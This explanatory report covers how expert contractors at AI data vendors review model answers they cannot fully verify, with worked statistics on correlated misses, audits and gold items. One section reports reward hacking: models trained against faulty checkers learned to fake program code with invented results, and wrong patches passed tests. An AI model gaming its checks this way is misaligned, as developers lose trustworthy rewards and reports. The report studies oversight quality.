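# How expert contract annotators check model answers they cannot fully verify

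## Who the contractors are and why some answers cannot be fully checked

Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, pay people with specialist knowledge to judge what the models write. For example, a doctor marks a model's answer about a drug right or wrong, and a programmer does the same for code. These expert contractors have a degree, a licence or a professional track record. They work by the hour or by the task, producing or judging the data that developers use to train and test AI. Most work through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages contractors and sells their work to developers. Well-known vendors include Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which runs the platform Outlier.

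A computer can check a program by running it and comparing the output with the correct one, but few other kinds of professional work can be checked this way, according to *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature in The Verge that draws on interviews with more than 30 contractors. Developers therefore pay professionals to judge the answers. But the professionals often cannot tell whether an answer is right either, at least with the time and sources they have. They approve some wrong answers, and it is difficult to find out which ones and why.

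### The workforce

Mercor publishes the most figures. When it raised $750 million in November 2026, at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive put its network at more than five million experts (Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Far fewer work at any one time. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. In January it paid about $2 million a day, at an average rate of $86 an hour, according to company figures reported by Angelo (2026) in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*. If 30,000 is a weekly headcount, as Dzieza reports, the average contractor now earns about $930 a week, or about eleven hours' pay at the January rate, so most of them probably work part-time.

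Other vendors have grown just as fast. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) that Handshake, which began as a job site for students, built an AI training business with about $1 billion in annual revenue in little more than a year, and that 60 to 70% of that revenue goes to the experts. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also names Micro1 and DataAnnotation, Surge AI's work platform.

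The customers are harder to identify, because the contracts forbid contractors to name them even when contractors find out who they are. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's clients, and Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) adds Meta. Meta may no longer be a client. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of a data breach.

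Pay varies widely, even within one profession. On 4 December 2026, the job-board tracker behind AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, the median advertised rate ranged from $24 an hour at the vendor Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Recruiters have offered more for narrow specialities. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that civil rights attorneys were offered $400 an hour. All these figures are offers, and they don't guarantee steady work.

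Contractors described as "experts" vary widely in experience and pay. For *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), a test of models on professional tasks, Mercor interviewed each candidate for 30 to 45 minutes, then paid the promising ones to take an assessment of one to two hours. The 137 people who worked on it had more than seven years' experience in their industry on average. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials for "a leading AI lab". Applicants need master's studies, or a bachelor's degree and two to three years of experience. They talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and take a brief paid assessment. A developer may receive data from either group under the same general description.

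### One task from prompt to developer

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests AI agents, models that carry out work in several steps with files and tools, on 50 simulated tax jobs. One job shows the difficulty a contractor faces in checking answers. A woman named Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether selling it in October 2026 or in January 2027 would be better for taxes. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gain if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An agent checked both dates and correctly concluded that either would work. It left out that Anna stops qualifying around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the tax break if the sale were delayed long enough.

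Suppose a vendor sends this exchange to a tax lawyer. She is the attempter, the contractor who does a task first. Depending on the project, she would either mark a single answer right or wrong, or score it, or choose the better of two answers shown side by side. She checks the two-year rule against both dates, finds the arithmetic correct and approves the answer. Every sentence in it is true, but it leaves one out, and nothing on the screen alerts her to the omission.

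Her verdict then goes to a reviewer, a contractor in a higher tier who approves, corrects or rejects the attempter's work. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes such a chain in detail, though for descriptions of video clips and not for a learned profession. Annotators receive base pay for each submission and a bonus if it is correct, which they lose if a reviewer has to fix their errors. Reviewers earn a bonus for mistakes they fix, get only base pay when they find none, and pay a penalty when they are wrong. Annotators can become reviewers after three good batches (about 100 videos). A person above both roles hears appeals and audits reviewers at random.

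An audit of this kind, also called a spot-check, covers only a sample of finished tasks. Vendors can also measure a checker's accuracy by hiding test questions, called gold items, among the ordinary tasks, but somebody must already know the answers. The video project had known answers, yet its new annotators typically needed six weeks to three months of paid training before they scored 90% on exams they had not seen.

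Finally, the vendor sends the reviewed tasks to the developer in a batch. According to Dzieza, work usually stops while the developer tries the data on its model, and it may start again with changed instructions. The lawyer in the example would probably never hear about the August deadline.

Developers use such judgements in training in two main ways. A developer can use many thousands of choices between answers to train a reward model, which predicts how a human would rate an answer. The reward model then scores more of the main model's output during training than any workforce could read, and training pushes the main model towards whatever scores well. Alternatively, an expert writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with points. A second AI model grades each new answer against the rubric, and the points become the reward. A rubric for Anna's case could give points for naming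 the deadline, but only if its author had thought of it.

Developers also use experts' judgements to test finished models, with benchmarks such as APEX and DAYJOB. The developer compares a model's work with an expert's rubric or with a reference answer, which graders treat as correct. The score helps the developer decide what to fix or release, but the test itself does not change the model.

A false approval is a wrong answer that a checker marks as right. Research papers call it a false positive. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that a checker marks as right. It is easily confused with the share of approved answers that are wrong, which also depends on how many answers were wrong to begin with. Suppose a checker approves every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, she approves 930, and about 3% of those are wrong. If 500 of the 1,000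 are wrong, she approves 650, and 23% of those are wrong.

Finally, agreement is how often two checkers give the same verdict, whether or not that verdict is right. For example, two tax lawyers may give the same wrong verdict because they both overlooked Anna's deadline.

### Four reasons a check stays incomplete

A contractor may lack expertise in the speciality a question concerns, because recruitment categories are much broader than specialities. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of false statements in medical answers, drew its medical adjudicators from a pool of general practitioners, and the people who made the first judgements included students in some form of medical training. That may be adequate for common questions. But suppose a model proposes a dose of a chemotherapy drug for a child with failing kidneys. A general practitioner can see that the answer names a real drug and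 adjusts for kidney function, as it should. Judging whether the dose is right requires a pediatric oncologist, and a doctor outside that speciality may not even know which protocol to consult.

Time is the commonest shortage, or at least the easiest to picture. A model produces a four-page proof in which every line resembles a textbook, and on the third page it exchanges a limit and an integral under conditions that do not permit the exchange. A competent mathematician can find the error. To do so she must work through every step and rebuild the ones the proof skips, because she has no way of knowing in advance that page three is the place to look. That might take an afternoon, and the vendor has quoted the developer a price that assumes something shorter. (One contractor told Dzieza that her target time per task, for writing prompts that defeat a model, fell from eight hours to three and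 a half.)

Contractors who check code often lack the evidence they need. A contractor may have to judge a proposed repair to a large program without access to the company's database, servers or users. The code may look correct and fail only when two customers place an order at the same moment. Running tests is of limited help because a test catches only the faults it exercises. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checking, cite an experiment on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, in which using 80 times as many tests lowered measured success rates by as much as 19 to 29%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, a program that searched for loopholes found a patch that passed the tests even though it was known to be wrong.

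Sometimes no settled answer exists. For example, an employer may ask whether a clause that bars former staff from joining a competitor would hold up under a new state law that no court has yet interpreted. Two good lawyers may disagree, and a confident memo on either side can be soundly argued from real cases. Money could in principle fix the other three shortages, but more hours or a better library would not settle this question. The reference answer in such a case is one professional's opinion, so a grader who marks the opposite view wrong is measuring agreement with that opinion.

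These shortages make each other worse. A checker working outside her speciality needs more time for the same answer, and one who is short of time will not look for sources. She can still judge whether the answer is fluent, orderly and confidently worded, but a wrong answer from a capable model can easily have those qualities too.

### Why a false approval does more harm than random noise

Training can survive a surprising number of mistaken verdicts, provided the mistakes are random. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, each answer earns 1 if the checker approves it and 0 if not, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. Let *a* be the false approval rate and *b* the share of right answers that the checker wrongly rejects. A wrong answer then earns *a* on average and a right one 1 − *b*. The difference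 is

J = 1 − *a* − *b*

and it measures how strongly training pulls towards right answers. With both error rates at 20%, J is 0.6: the pull is weaker, but it points the right way. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to be wrong.

Experiments support this, within limits. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that J was only 0.2. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when they reversed 30%. In experiments on code generation, random false approvals did more harm than random false rejections at the same value of J.

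The formula assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being approved. But a convincing wrong answer is approved because of some property it has, and a model can learn to produce that property. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such errors by training small models on sums with decimals, for which a program can check every answer perfectly, and building particular faults into the checker. One faulty checker rejected right answers in a certain format. The models learned to avoid that format, and training only took longer. Another checker approved wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about the fiftieth step, the model had learned to come close and the checker was approving nearly 100% of its wrong answers. Almost every answer then earned full reward, so training no longer moved the model from close to correct.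 A third checker approved anything that contained the word "python". The model began writing imitation program code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

The overall error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that one pattern of false approvals caused collapse, while another with a strictly higher error rate caused only a plateau. Whether the model can find the fault and use it to gain reward matters more. The gain also has to be fairly reliable, since the model did not exploit a trigger word that produced false approvals only half the time. In a programming study that Gupta and Joshi also cite, tests that passed some wrong programs inflated the reward during training but barely changed accuracy on new problems.

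All of these checkers were programs, so extending the findings to human contractors is an inference, though it seems a fair one. *Rate or Fate* (2026), another study of imperfect rewards, treats errors in human annotation as a direct source of errors in the reward. Contractors who share the same instructions, time limit and gaps in knowledge are likely to miss the same things, and a model can learn from such consistent errors. A reward model trained on their verdicts would repeat these errors in millions of further judgements. If tax lawyers regularly approve answers like the one Anna received, the model learns that an adviser may stop at the question the client asked.

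When a test's reference answer is wrong, graders mark down the models that get the question right. According to Gupta and Joshi, wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, even though anyone with a computer can check the code by running it.

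## What vendors' documents say about tiers, review and audits

Vendors expect contractors to make mistakes, and their handbooks and help pages describe several layers of checks. Some of these documents are written for contractors, and others are manuals for customers who set up labeling projects on the vendor's software. Those projects may involve judging a legal memo or drawing boxes around dogs in photographs. The customer manuals are more detailed, so the clearest public accounts of review often concern simpler tasks than the ones experts do.

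For answers that a contractor cannot fully check, the most important details are what she should do when she is unsure whether an answer is right, and whether the vendor scores her on being right or on following instructions. Vendors write a good deal about unclear instructions but almost nothing about clear questions whose answers the contractor does not know.

### Entry tests and credentials

A new contributor to Outlier typically spends 30 to 90 minutes creating an account, choosing areas of expertise and taking skill screenings, according to Outlier's *Frequently asked questions*. Individual projects then set their own tests. According to Outlier's *Contributor Facing FAQs*, a help article that appears on a demonstration site of the software company Zendesk and not at Outlier's own address, these tests are scored automatically, nobody may retake them, and people who fail do not learn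 which answers fell short. Automatic scoring presumably needs an answer key or a rubric written in advance, in which case the tests measure how people handle questions that somebody has already settled.

When Mercor selects people for a project, it considers interviews, work experience, education, Google Scholar citations and profiles on GitHub, where programmers publish code. Its contractor handbook describes paid work trials and background checks that cover identity, credentials and criminal history. Mercor may automatically revoke the contract of anyone who fails the check before onboarding. Labelbox, which sells labeling software and runs a network of experts called Alignerr, advertises "the top 3% of data talent", whom it selects through human vetting and AI-assisted interviews. But a low acceptance rate depends on how many people apply and doesn't measure how accurate the accepted experts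 are.

A credential check can confirm that the tax lawyer who approved the advice to Anna has a licence, but not whether she would notice a deadline that the advice left out.

### Promotion to reviewer

Scale AI's *Add Review Levels*, a help page for software called Scale Studio, describes the same two roles, attempter and reviewer. Rejected tasks go back to attempters, and a person who holds both roles gets any waiting reviews before new tasks. Once a customer turns review on, every task must be reviewed. Scale generally recommends a single review level to customers who run their own labeling projects, so two people normally work on each task. The copy of the page is on a preview server and is marked "Updated 3 years ago", so Scale may well organise its current expert projects differently.

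Other documents describe more stages of review. According to *How quality works*, from the vendor micro1, fellow contractors check a task first, the operations team may check it again, and the client gives final approval in some projects. Scale AI's *Auditing evaluations*, a manual for a different Scale product, allows two levels of audit after the original work and requires a different person at each stage.

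*How to Review Tasks in Label Studio*, a guide from HumanSignal, the company behind the widely used labeling program, says a second reviewer may do a final audit or may cast the deciding vote when the annotator and the first reviewer disagree. In the deciding-vote arrangement, the second reviewer never sees a wrong answer that both the annotator and the first reviewer accepted.

Workers can be promoted for accuracy on gold items. Scale AI's *Project Setup Glossary* describes this practice on Rapid, a service in which customers design a project and Scale's workforce does the labeling. Attempters who do well on these hidden test tasks may become reviewers, and reviewers who do badly may become attempters again. Remotasks, Scale's older platform for general labeling work, had a third tier, described in its document *Super Reviewers*. Super reviewers checked the reviewers' corrections against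 the project's rules, especially rules that had recently changed. To join them, a worker had to submit accurate work on time, keep a clean record and master a particular project. Super reviewers got the highest pay for accurate tasks and first choice of work.

Mercor also recruits for review roles directly. Its *Quality Control Academy Fellowship* is a three-hour online course, open to professionals from any discipline, that pays $50 to $150 and prepares people to audit tasks, prompts and rubrics. *Expert Reviewer (PhD Degree or Professors Preferred)* pays $50 to $70 an hour for checking large volumes of text for factual accuracy and logical consistency. *Legal Reviewer* pays $60 an hour for writing rubrics and running quality control on commercial legal documents, including employment records, insurance policies, litigation files and tax filings. According to the listing, "Breadth matters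 far more than great depth in any single practice area."

A reviewer therefore ranks above the attempter but doesn't necessarily know more about the question. A generalist of this kind who reviewed the tax lawyer's verdict on Anna's condo would have the final say but would probably know less tax law than the lawyer.

### Instructions to reviewers

Outlier's *What It Takes to Give a Good Review* teaches new reviewers that their job is to judge whether someone else's answer meets a set of standards, whereas a contributor's job is to produce the best answer. A reviewer should tie each grade to a specific standard, trace each mistake to its cause, and apply the standards the same way every time, even when a case is messy. Outlier says consistency matters because a reviewer who misreads a standard repeats the error in everything she grades, while a contributor's mistake affects only one task.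 It calls this the multiplier effect.

The same guide's example of good feedback is about formatting. It says that the response broke a rule requiring every block of code to name its programming language, and that page 3 of the guidelines has an example. Outlier mentions lenient grading of accuracy as an error that can spread, but it gives no method for checking a factual claim. It mainly asks reviewers to be consistent, which doesn't prevent them from making the same mistake every time. If the standards omit deadlines, a reviewer can approve every answer like Anna's and tie each approval to a standard that the answer does meet.

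HumanSignal asks much more of its reviewers. They should approach a task as if doing it from scratch, evaluate every factual claim in the model's response, and confirm that the first worker looked for hallucinations (facts the model made up). They should not assume that a task is free of mistakes because it is long or because a specialist did it, and they should not penalise a colleague for reaching the right conclusion in a different way.

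This is the strictest rule in any of these documents. A reviewer who followed it literally would need about as much time as the first worker, or more if she knew less about the subject. The program's dashboard shows how many reviews she completed, how long she spent, and what proportions of tasks she accepted, fixed and rejected. Nobody could tell from these figures whether she had verified each fact or skimmed the page. Even a perfect check of every statement would miss the deadline in Anna's case.

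Mercor's *Write great instructions* advises clients to write a grading rubric for reviewers, use the same one when experts review each other, and make it visible to everyone on the project. Sharing the rubric makes verdicts easier to compare and means they surprise contractors less often. It also leads attempters and reviewers to look for the same faults, so both are likely to miss a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mercor's course for auditors encourages a "spec-first" approach, which starts from the project's written requirements. It lists accuracy errors as one of several kinds of problem, alongside mismatches between prompt and rubric, overspecified criteria, personal data and copyright.

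The expected pace can rule out a thorough check. Claru's *Data Quality Analyst* (2026), a job listing from another data vendor, gives 200 to 400 items as a reviewer's typical daily workload. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 72 to 144 seconds for each item. That may be enough for simple labels, but nobody could verify a detailed medical answer in that time. The reviewer must also write a short justification for every rejection. The listing mentions none for approvals, so a reviewer in doubt can approve more quickly than reject.

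### Gold items, scores and removal

Scale's manual for Rapid gives the fullest account of gold items. Workers first read the instructions and complete training tasks. They then complete a few evaluation tasks without knowing they are being tested, and those who do badly leave the project. The others begin ordinary work, which includes more hidden evaluation tasks at intervals. The customer creates the evaluation tasks and can draw on finished work from a small trial round, which Scale calls a calibration batch. Scale describes the calibration score as a gauge of how well workers understand the instructions and label the data, and generally recommends a score of at least 80% before full production.

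The "known" answer to a gold item is thus the answer the customer considers right. This works well for tasks like drawing a box around a dog, but the customer may have no answer for a hard point of tax law. Accuracy on gold items may therefore overstate accuracy on the hardest ordinary items.

Mercor recommends "golden tasks" too, mainly so that everyone understands the grading criteria the same way. It also tells clients to check an evaluator's first few tasks closely before assigning more. On Mercor's own platform, a new contractor normally handles one task at a time until a reviewer approves the first, according to its *RL Studio (RLS)*. Many AI developers have several evaluators rate the same response. Mercor interprets high agreement among them as a sign that the instructions and rubric are clear, which is reasonable, though agreement doesn't show that the ratings are correct.

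Labeling software can make the final decision depend on agreement between annotators. Encord's *Tasker review*, a manual for another labeling program, describes a type of project in which two or more annotators label the same item. The reviewer identifies the annotators who agree and selects the best set of labels from theirs, but cannot add or edit a label. A reviewer who notices something that all the annotators missed can therefore reject their work but not correct it.

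On ordinary tasks, a contractor's score often depends on her reviewer's judgment. For example, micro1 tracks quality scores based on review results, along with time per task and adherence to guidelines. If the attempter and reviewer both accept the same wrong answer, the attempter's score does not fall. If she spends an extra hour finding the source that proves the answer wrong, her time per task gets worse, and her quality score improves only if the reviewer recognises that she was right.

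Contractors can lose work because of poor scores. Outlier's *Why have my projects been disabled or removed?*, another help article on a Zendesk demonstration site, says that a significant drop in accuracy or numerous bad reviews can lead to permanent removal from a project. Poor work on several projects can also mean fewer offers later. Outlier does not tell individuals why they lost a project. Mercor's *Project offboarding* lists missed deadlines, substandard work, and repeated revisions combined with poor communication as reasons for offboarding. A project lead may first set a trial period with specific expectations, then end the contract if the work does not improve. *Project Release and Termination*, from iMerit, a vendor with a similar network of experts, promises regular feedback during a project and says that people released from one project are not necessarily barred from later ones.

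Some conduct rules could get in the way of checking. Outlier's reasons for removal include using AI tools to complete tasks and repeatedly leaving a task active while browsing other websites. Its *Community Guidelines* require people to complete tasks by themselves. These rules are meant to give customers the human judgement they are paying for and to keep Outlier from paying for idle time. Read literally, though, they could discourage a doctor from searching the literature with a task open or asking a colleague about an unfamiliar drug. The article on removal makes no explicit exception for research.

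### Audits of finished work

In Scale Studio, the customer's own managers and administrators audit the work, and Scale AI recommends that they check 10 to 20% of tasks. An audit improves a task only if the auditor can recognise an error that two people have already missed.

Customers of other Scale products can audit too. Scale AI's *Pro* documentation describes a screen for inspecting a random sample of tasks, and according to its *Quality Tab*, the auditor accepts, rejects or fixes each one. Scale AI's *Advanced Settings* describes an option that sends rejected tasks back for automatic rework at a 50% surcharge, and another that adds rejected work to the instructions as examples of common errors. A third option warns workers when they pick a category that others often confuse with a different one.

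This lets workers learn from mistakes that auditors find. Claru's *Annotation Audit Specialist* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which auditors sample finished batches and report systematic errors, such as a label misapplied throughout a batch, so that the team lead can update the guidelines. But the auditors' own mistakes never enter the instructions as warnings. If an auditor rejects good work because of a misunderstanding, automatic updating could even add what the worker did correctly to the list of things to avoid.

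### When a contractor cannot tell

AfterQuery's *Quality Standards and Best Practices* gives contractors the most explicit advice about uncertainty. When in doubt, they should ask for clarification instead of guessing, send specific questions with examples, and wait for a reply before going on. They should also document their reasoning in difficult cases and report content that is unclear or appears to have quality problems.

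Most of this advice is about unclear guidelines and items that fit no category. Clarifying the instructions will not help a doctor who has clearly been told to mark a dose right or wrong but does not know the correct dose. She could perhaps report the answer as a quality concern, but AfterQuery does not say whether she may leave it without a verdict, and it measures her performance partly by timeliness.

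Other companies provide channels for questions without saying much about when to use them. On one Scale platform, a worker can flag a task and leave a comment for the auditor. Rapid has a project setting that lets workers report edge cases, meaning situations the instructions do not cover. Mercor recommends a Slack channel or shared document for the same purpose, with a running log of the answers. HumanSignal gives the example of a prompt that asks for "a handful of ideas". Workers may disagree about how many that is, so the team lead should decide for everyone. Such a ruling can settle what an instruction means, but not a question of fact such as whether a chemotherapy dose is safe.

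Outlier's advice concerns whole projects. If a contractor wants to leave a project the system has matched her to, Outlier encourages her to explore the project's topics and become proficient, adding "don't give up!" She may also stop and wait for another project, which Outlier says will not reduce the number she is offered. The article does not cover the more ordinary case of a contractor who can judge most of the answers in a project but not a particular one.

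The grading form may not have a score for uncertainty either. Mercor proposes rating truthfulness as "no issues", "minor issues" or "major issues". An evaluator who has confirmed every claim would choose "no issues". One who has found nothing wrong because she could not check the claims would probably choose it too, since the scale has no value for unchecked claims. She could mention her doubts in the form's free-text field, where evaluators explain why they preferred one response to another. But if the developer uses only the scores, it cannot distinguish answers that an expert verified from answers in which she simply found no errors.

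### Published quality claims

These documents are evidence of the procedure vendors intend, but they cannot establish that reviewers follow it when a deadline is close. They rarely include results.

Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* gives the closest figure to a published error rate, reporting that AI labs accept 97% of the company's data on the first pass. This measures customer satisfaction at delivery, which may differ from accuracy because labs can accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. If an annotator approved a convincing but wrong answer and the lab also missed the error, that answer would count towards the 97%.

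Labelbox offers to redo a dataset for free if it does not meet the customer's quality standards, which again leaves the customer to find the errors. Claru aims to keep delivered data above 95% accuracy, as judged by auditors who apply the project's rubric to a sample. In a 2023 account of its work for Anthropic, Surge AI credits "proprietary quality control technology" and expert labelers but does not describe a procedure that an outsider could assess.

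None of these companies appears to have published what share of the answers in its expert data are still wrong after review. Such counts are possible for at least some kinds of data, and vendors have made them for datasets that others built. In 2022, Surge AI reported that 30% of a Google dataset of emotions in Reddit comments was mislabeled, and that 36% of the rows in HellaSwag, a popular test for language models, contained errors. Surge AI's blog, which runs to December 2026, lists no comparable count for the data it sells.

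## How many errors layered review and spot-checks can catch

A hypothetical example shows roughly how many errors layered review can catch. Suppose a model answers 1,000 tax questions and gets 200 wrong, and a checker approves 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Real experts' approval rates vary with the subject.

She approves 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers falls from 20% of the 1,000 she receives to 10% of the 800 she approves. Her verdict is correct on 840 of the 1,000, so her employer could truthfully call her 84% accurate, even though she approves two out of every five wrong answers.

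### Adding a second reviewer

A reviewer with the same two rates then checks the 800 approved answers. If the two err independently, she is no more likely than the first checker to miss these errors, so she approves 40% of the 80 wrong answers. That leaves 32 wrong answers among the 680 she approves, or 4.7%.

If she instead approves 80% of the wrong answers that the first checker let through, 64 survive, or 9% of the 712 answers she approves. The vendor has paid for a complete second review that removed 16 wrong answers instead of 48. She still rejects 72 right answers, more than four for every wrong one she catches. If she approved all 80 wrong answers, the wrong share would rise to 11%, because she would be removing only right ones.

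| Checks | Wrong answers left | Right answers left | Wrong share of approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| Two, with independent misses | 32 | 648 | 4.7% |
| Two, the second approving 80% of the wrong answers left | 64 | 648 | 9% |
| Five, each later one approving 80% of the wrong answers left | 33 | 472 | 6.5% |

When checkers' misses are this correlated, the vendor needs five checkers to leave about as few wrong answers as two independent checkers would. Together, the five also reject 328 of the 800 right answers.

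### Why convincing errors get past both

Two checkers who never confer can still miss the same wrong answers. Suppose 100 of 200 wrong answers contain obvious mistakes that every checker catches. The other 100 are convincing, and any checker has an 80% chance of approving each one, so her false approval rate over all 200 is 40%. On average, the first checker approves 80 wrong answers, all of them convincing. The second sees only those 80 and approves about 64. Her false approval rate on them is 80% rather than 40% because the first review removed the easy cases.

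Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula for a writer of software and a tester, and it works equally well for two reviewers:

chance that both miss = (first miss rate × second miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together from one answer to the next. It is positive whenever the same cases tend to be hard for everyone. In the example, the product of the miss rates is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding the covariance, also 0.16, gives 0.32, so both checkers miss the same 64 of the 200 wrong answers. The idea comes from Eckhardt and Lee's *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software*, which is about running several versions of a program as backups for one another.

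The best-known test of whether people make mistakes independently is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. The programs used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Of the 27, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of a million tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. Four of the programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Even the most experienced real-time programmer's version contained several faults that also appeared in other people's.

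Every program had already passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common misconceptions, much as the first checker above removes the obvious errors. Data labeling shows a similar pattern, though judging an answer is a different task from writing a program. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed 500 items in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another. Errors varied much more from item to item than from person to person (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on their model's scale). But they defined an error as a departure from the consensus, so a mistake that everybody made would have counted as correct.

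Some misses are close to random, and a second look is good at catching those. In the experiments reported in *Errors in visual search*, people seemed to miss clearly visible targets almost entirely by chance, but they missed more of the hard-to-see targets consistently. If a tired tax lawyer misreads a date, a colleague will probably read it correctly. But a second review doesn't help if neither lawyer thinks to ask when Anna's tax break expires.

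In tiered review, the reviewer generally sees the attempter's verdict, which may make the correlation worse. Ghanem points out that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, and a colleague's verdict could well have the same effect. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) warn of a similar bias when annotators only have to say whether a suggested label is correct.

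More reviewers of the same kind bring rapidly diminishing returns. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a standard formula from survey sampling to work out how many independent opinions a panel is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of reviewers and ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for none to 1 for identical misses. In the invented example ρ is two-thirds, so two reviewers are worth 1.2 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is worth more than 1.5. (This describes how much an average of their votes is worth. Where one rejection is enough to stop an answer, extra reviewers do keep catching a few more.)

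Ghanem and Al-Bander wrote about AI auditors that share a model with the system they audit. Adding more of these auditors does not catch faults that the shared model misses, and in their calculation a single auditor built on different components does better than an unlimited number of similar ones. For contractors, the equivalent would be a reviewer from another speciality, or one with a source that the attempter lacked. For example, a pediatric oncologist could catch a wrong chemotherapy dose that any number of general practitioners would approve.

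### What an audit of a sample finds

Suppose the vendor audits 15% of the 800 answers that the first checker approved, instead of reviewing them all again. That is in the middle of the 10 to 20% that Scale AI recommends. The auditor opens 120 answers, of which about 12 are wrong. If, like the first checker, she approves 40% of the wrong answers she sees, she catches about 7. About 73 of the 80 wrong answers that the first checker approved still go to the developer. A perfect auditor would catch only 12, and one who approved 80% of the first checker's misses would catch two or three.

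The auditor would also reject about 11 of the 108 right answers in her sample, so most of her 18 rejections would be mistaken. If the contractors appealed and won all 11, the audit's error rate would be about 6%, when the true rate is 10%.

An audit corrects few errors directly, but a vendor can still use it to decide whether a batch is bad enough to redo. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) found in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that projects rarely justify their sample sizes or state a margin of error. A perfect auditor who checks 120 of 800 answers would usually find between 6 and 18 wrong ones, so the estimated error rate could be anywhere from 5 to 15%. Smaller samples give less precise estimates. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, re-checked 40 verdicts and found no disagreement, but the true disagreement rate could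 still have been as high as about 7%. The second judge was also an AI model, so the study counts the result as agreement between models, not as verification.

Klie and colleagues recommend acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing. The inspector rejects the whole batch if a sample contains more than a set number of errors, instead of estimating the error rate. This can take up to 50% fewer inspections for the same statistical guarantees. It also means an audit affects more than the answers it samples, since a dozen errors in a sample can send all 800 answers back.

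The guarantees hold only if the auditor recognises errors. Suppose a batch passes with at most 9 wrong answers found in the sample of 120. A perfect auditor would find about 12 and usually reject the batch. The auditor in the example would find about 7 and usually accept it, even if she never marked a right answer wrong.

### What gold items can measure

Gold items can show whether a particular checker is accurate, which an audit by an equally fallible colleague cannot. They need a lot of items to do it well. If a checker's true accuracy is 80% and she sees 20 gold items, the standard error of her score is

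√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percentage points. Scores between 14 and 18 out of 20 would be quite ordinary for her. With a pass mark of 80%, somebody whose true accuracy is only 70% would still pass about one time in four. Halving the standard error takes 80 items.

Twenty is a realistic number. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a worker who provides 400 labels would get 20. In *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, the engineer Heeba Khan describes a checking system for recordings from a health hotline in Mozambique, with 3 gold items hidden in every batch of 30. An annotator there would need seven batches to see 20. Vendors can't keep reusing a few good items, because workers start to recognise them.

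The false approval rate is harder still to measure, because only gold items with wrong answers count towards it. If 10 of the 20 are wrong and the checker's true rate is 40%, the standard error is about 15 points. A vendor could include more wrong answers, but that may change how checkers behave. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of cases as when they appeared in 50%. Trained radiologists also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A checker who does well on a gold set with many errors may therefore do worse on ordinary work, especially if the model is seldom wrong.

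A more basic limit is that gold items can test only for errors that an expert has already found or someone has planted. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that gold items should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. Such items suit their purpose of checking whether annotators are making an effort. But an error that has deceived every expert so far cannot become a gold item, because the vendor has recorded it as correct. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects and heard a related concern that gold labels will systematically fail to catch problems if they don't represent the real task.

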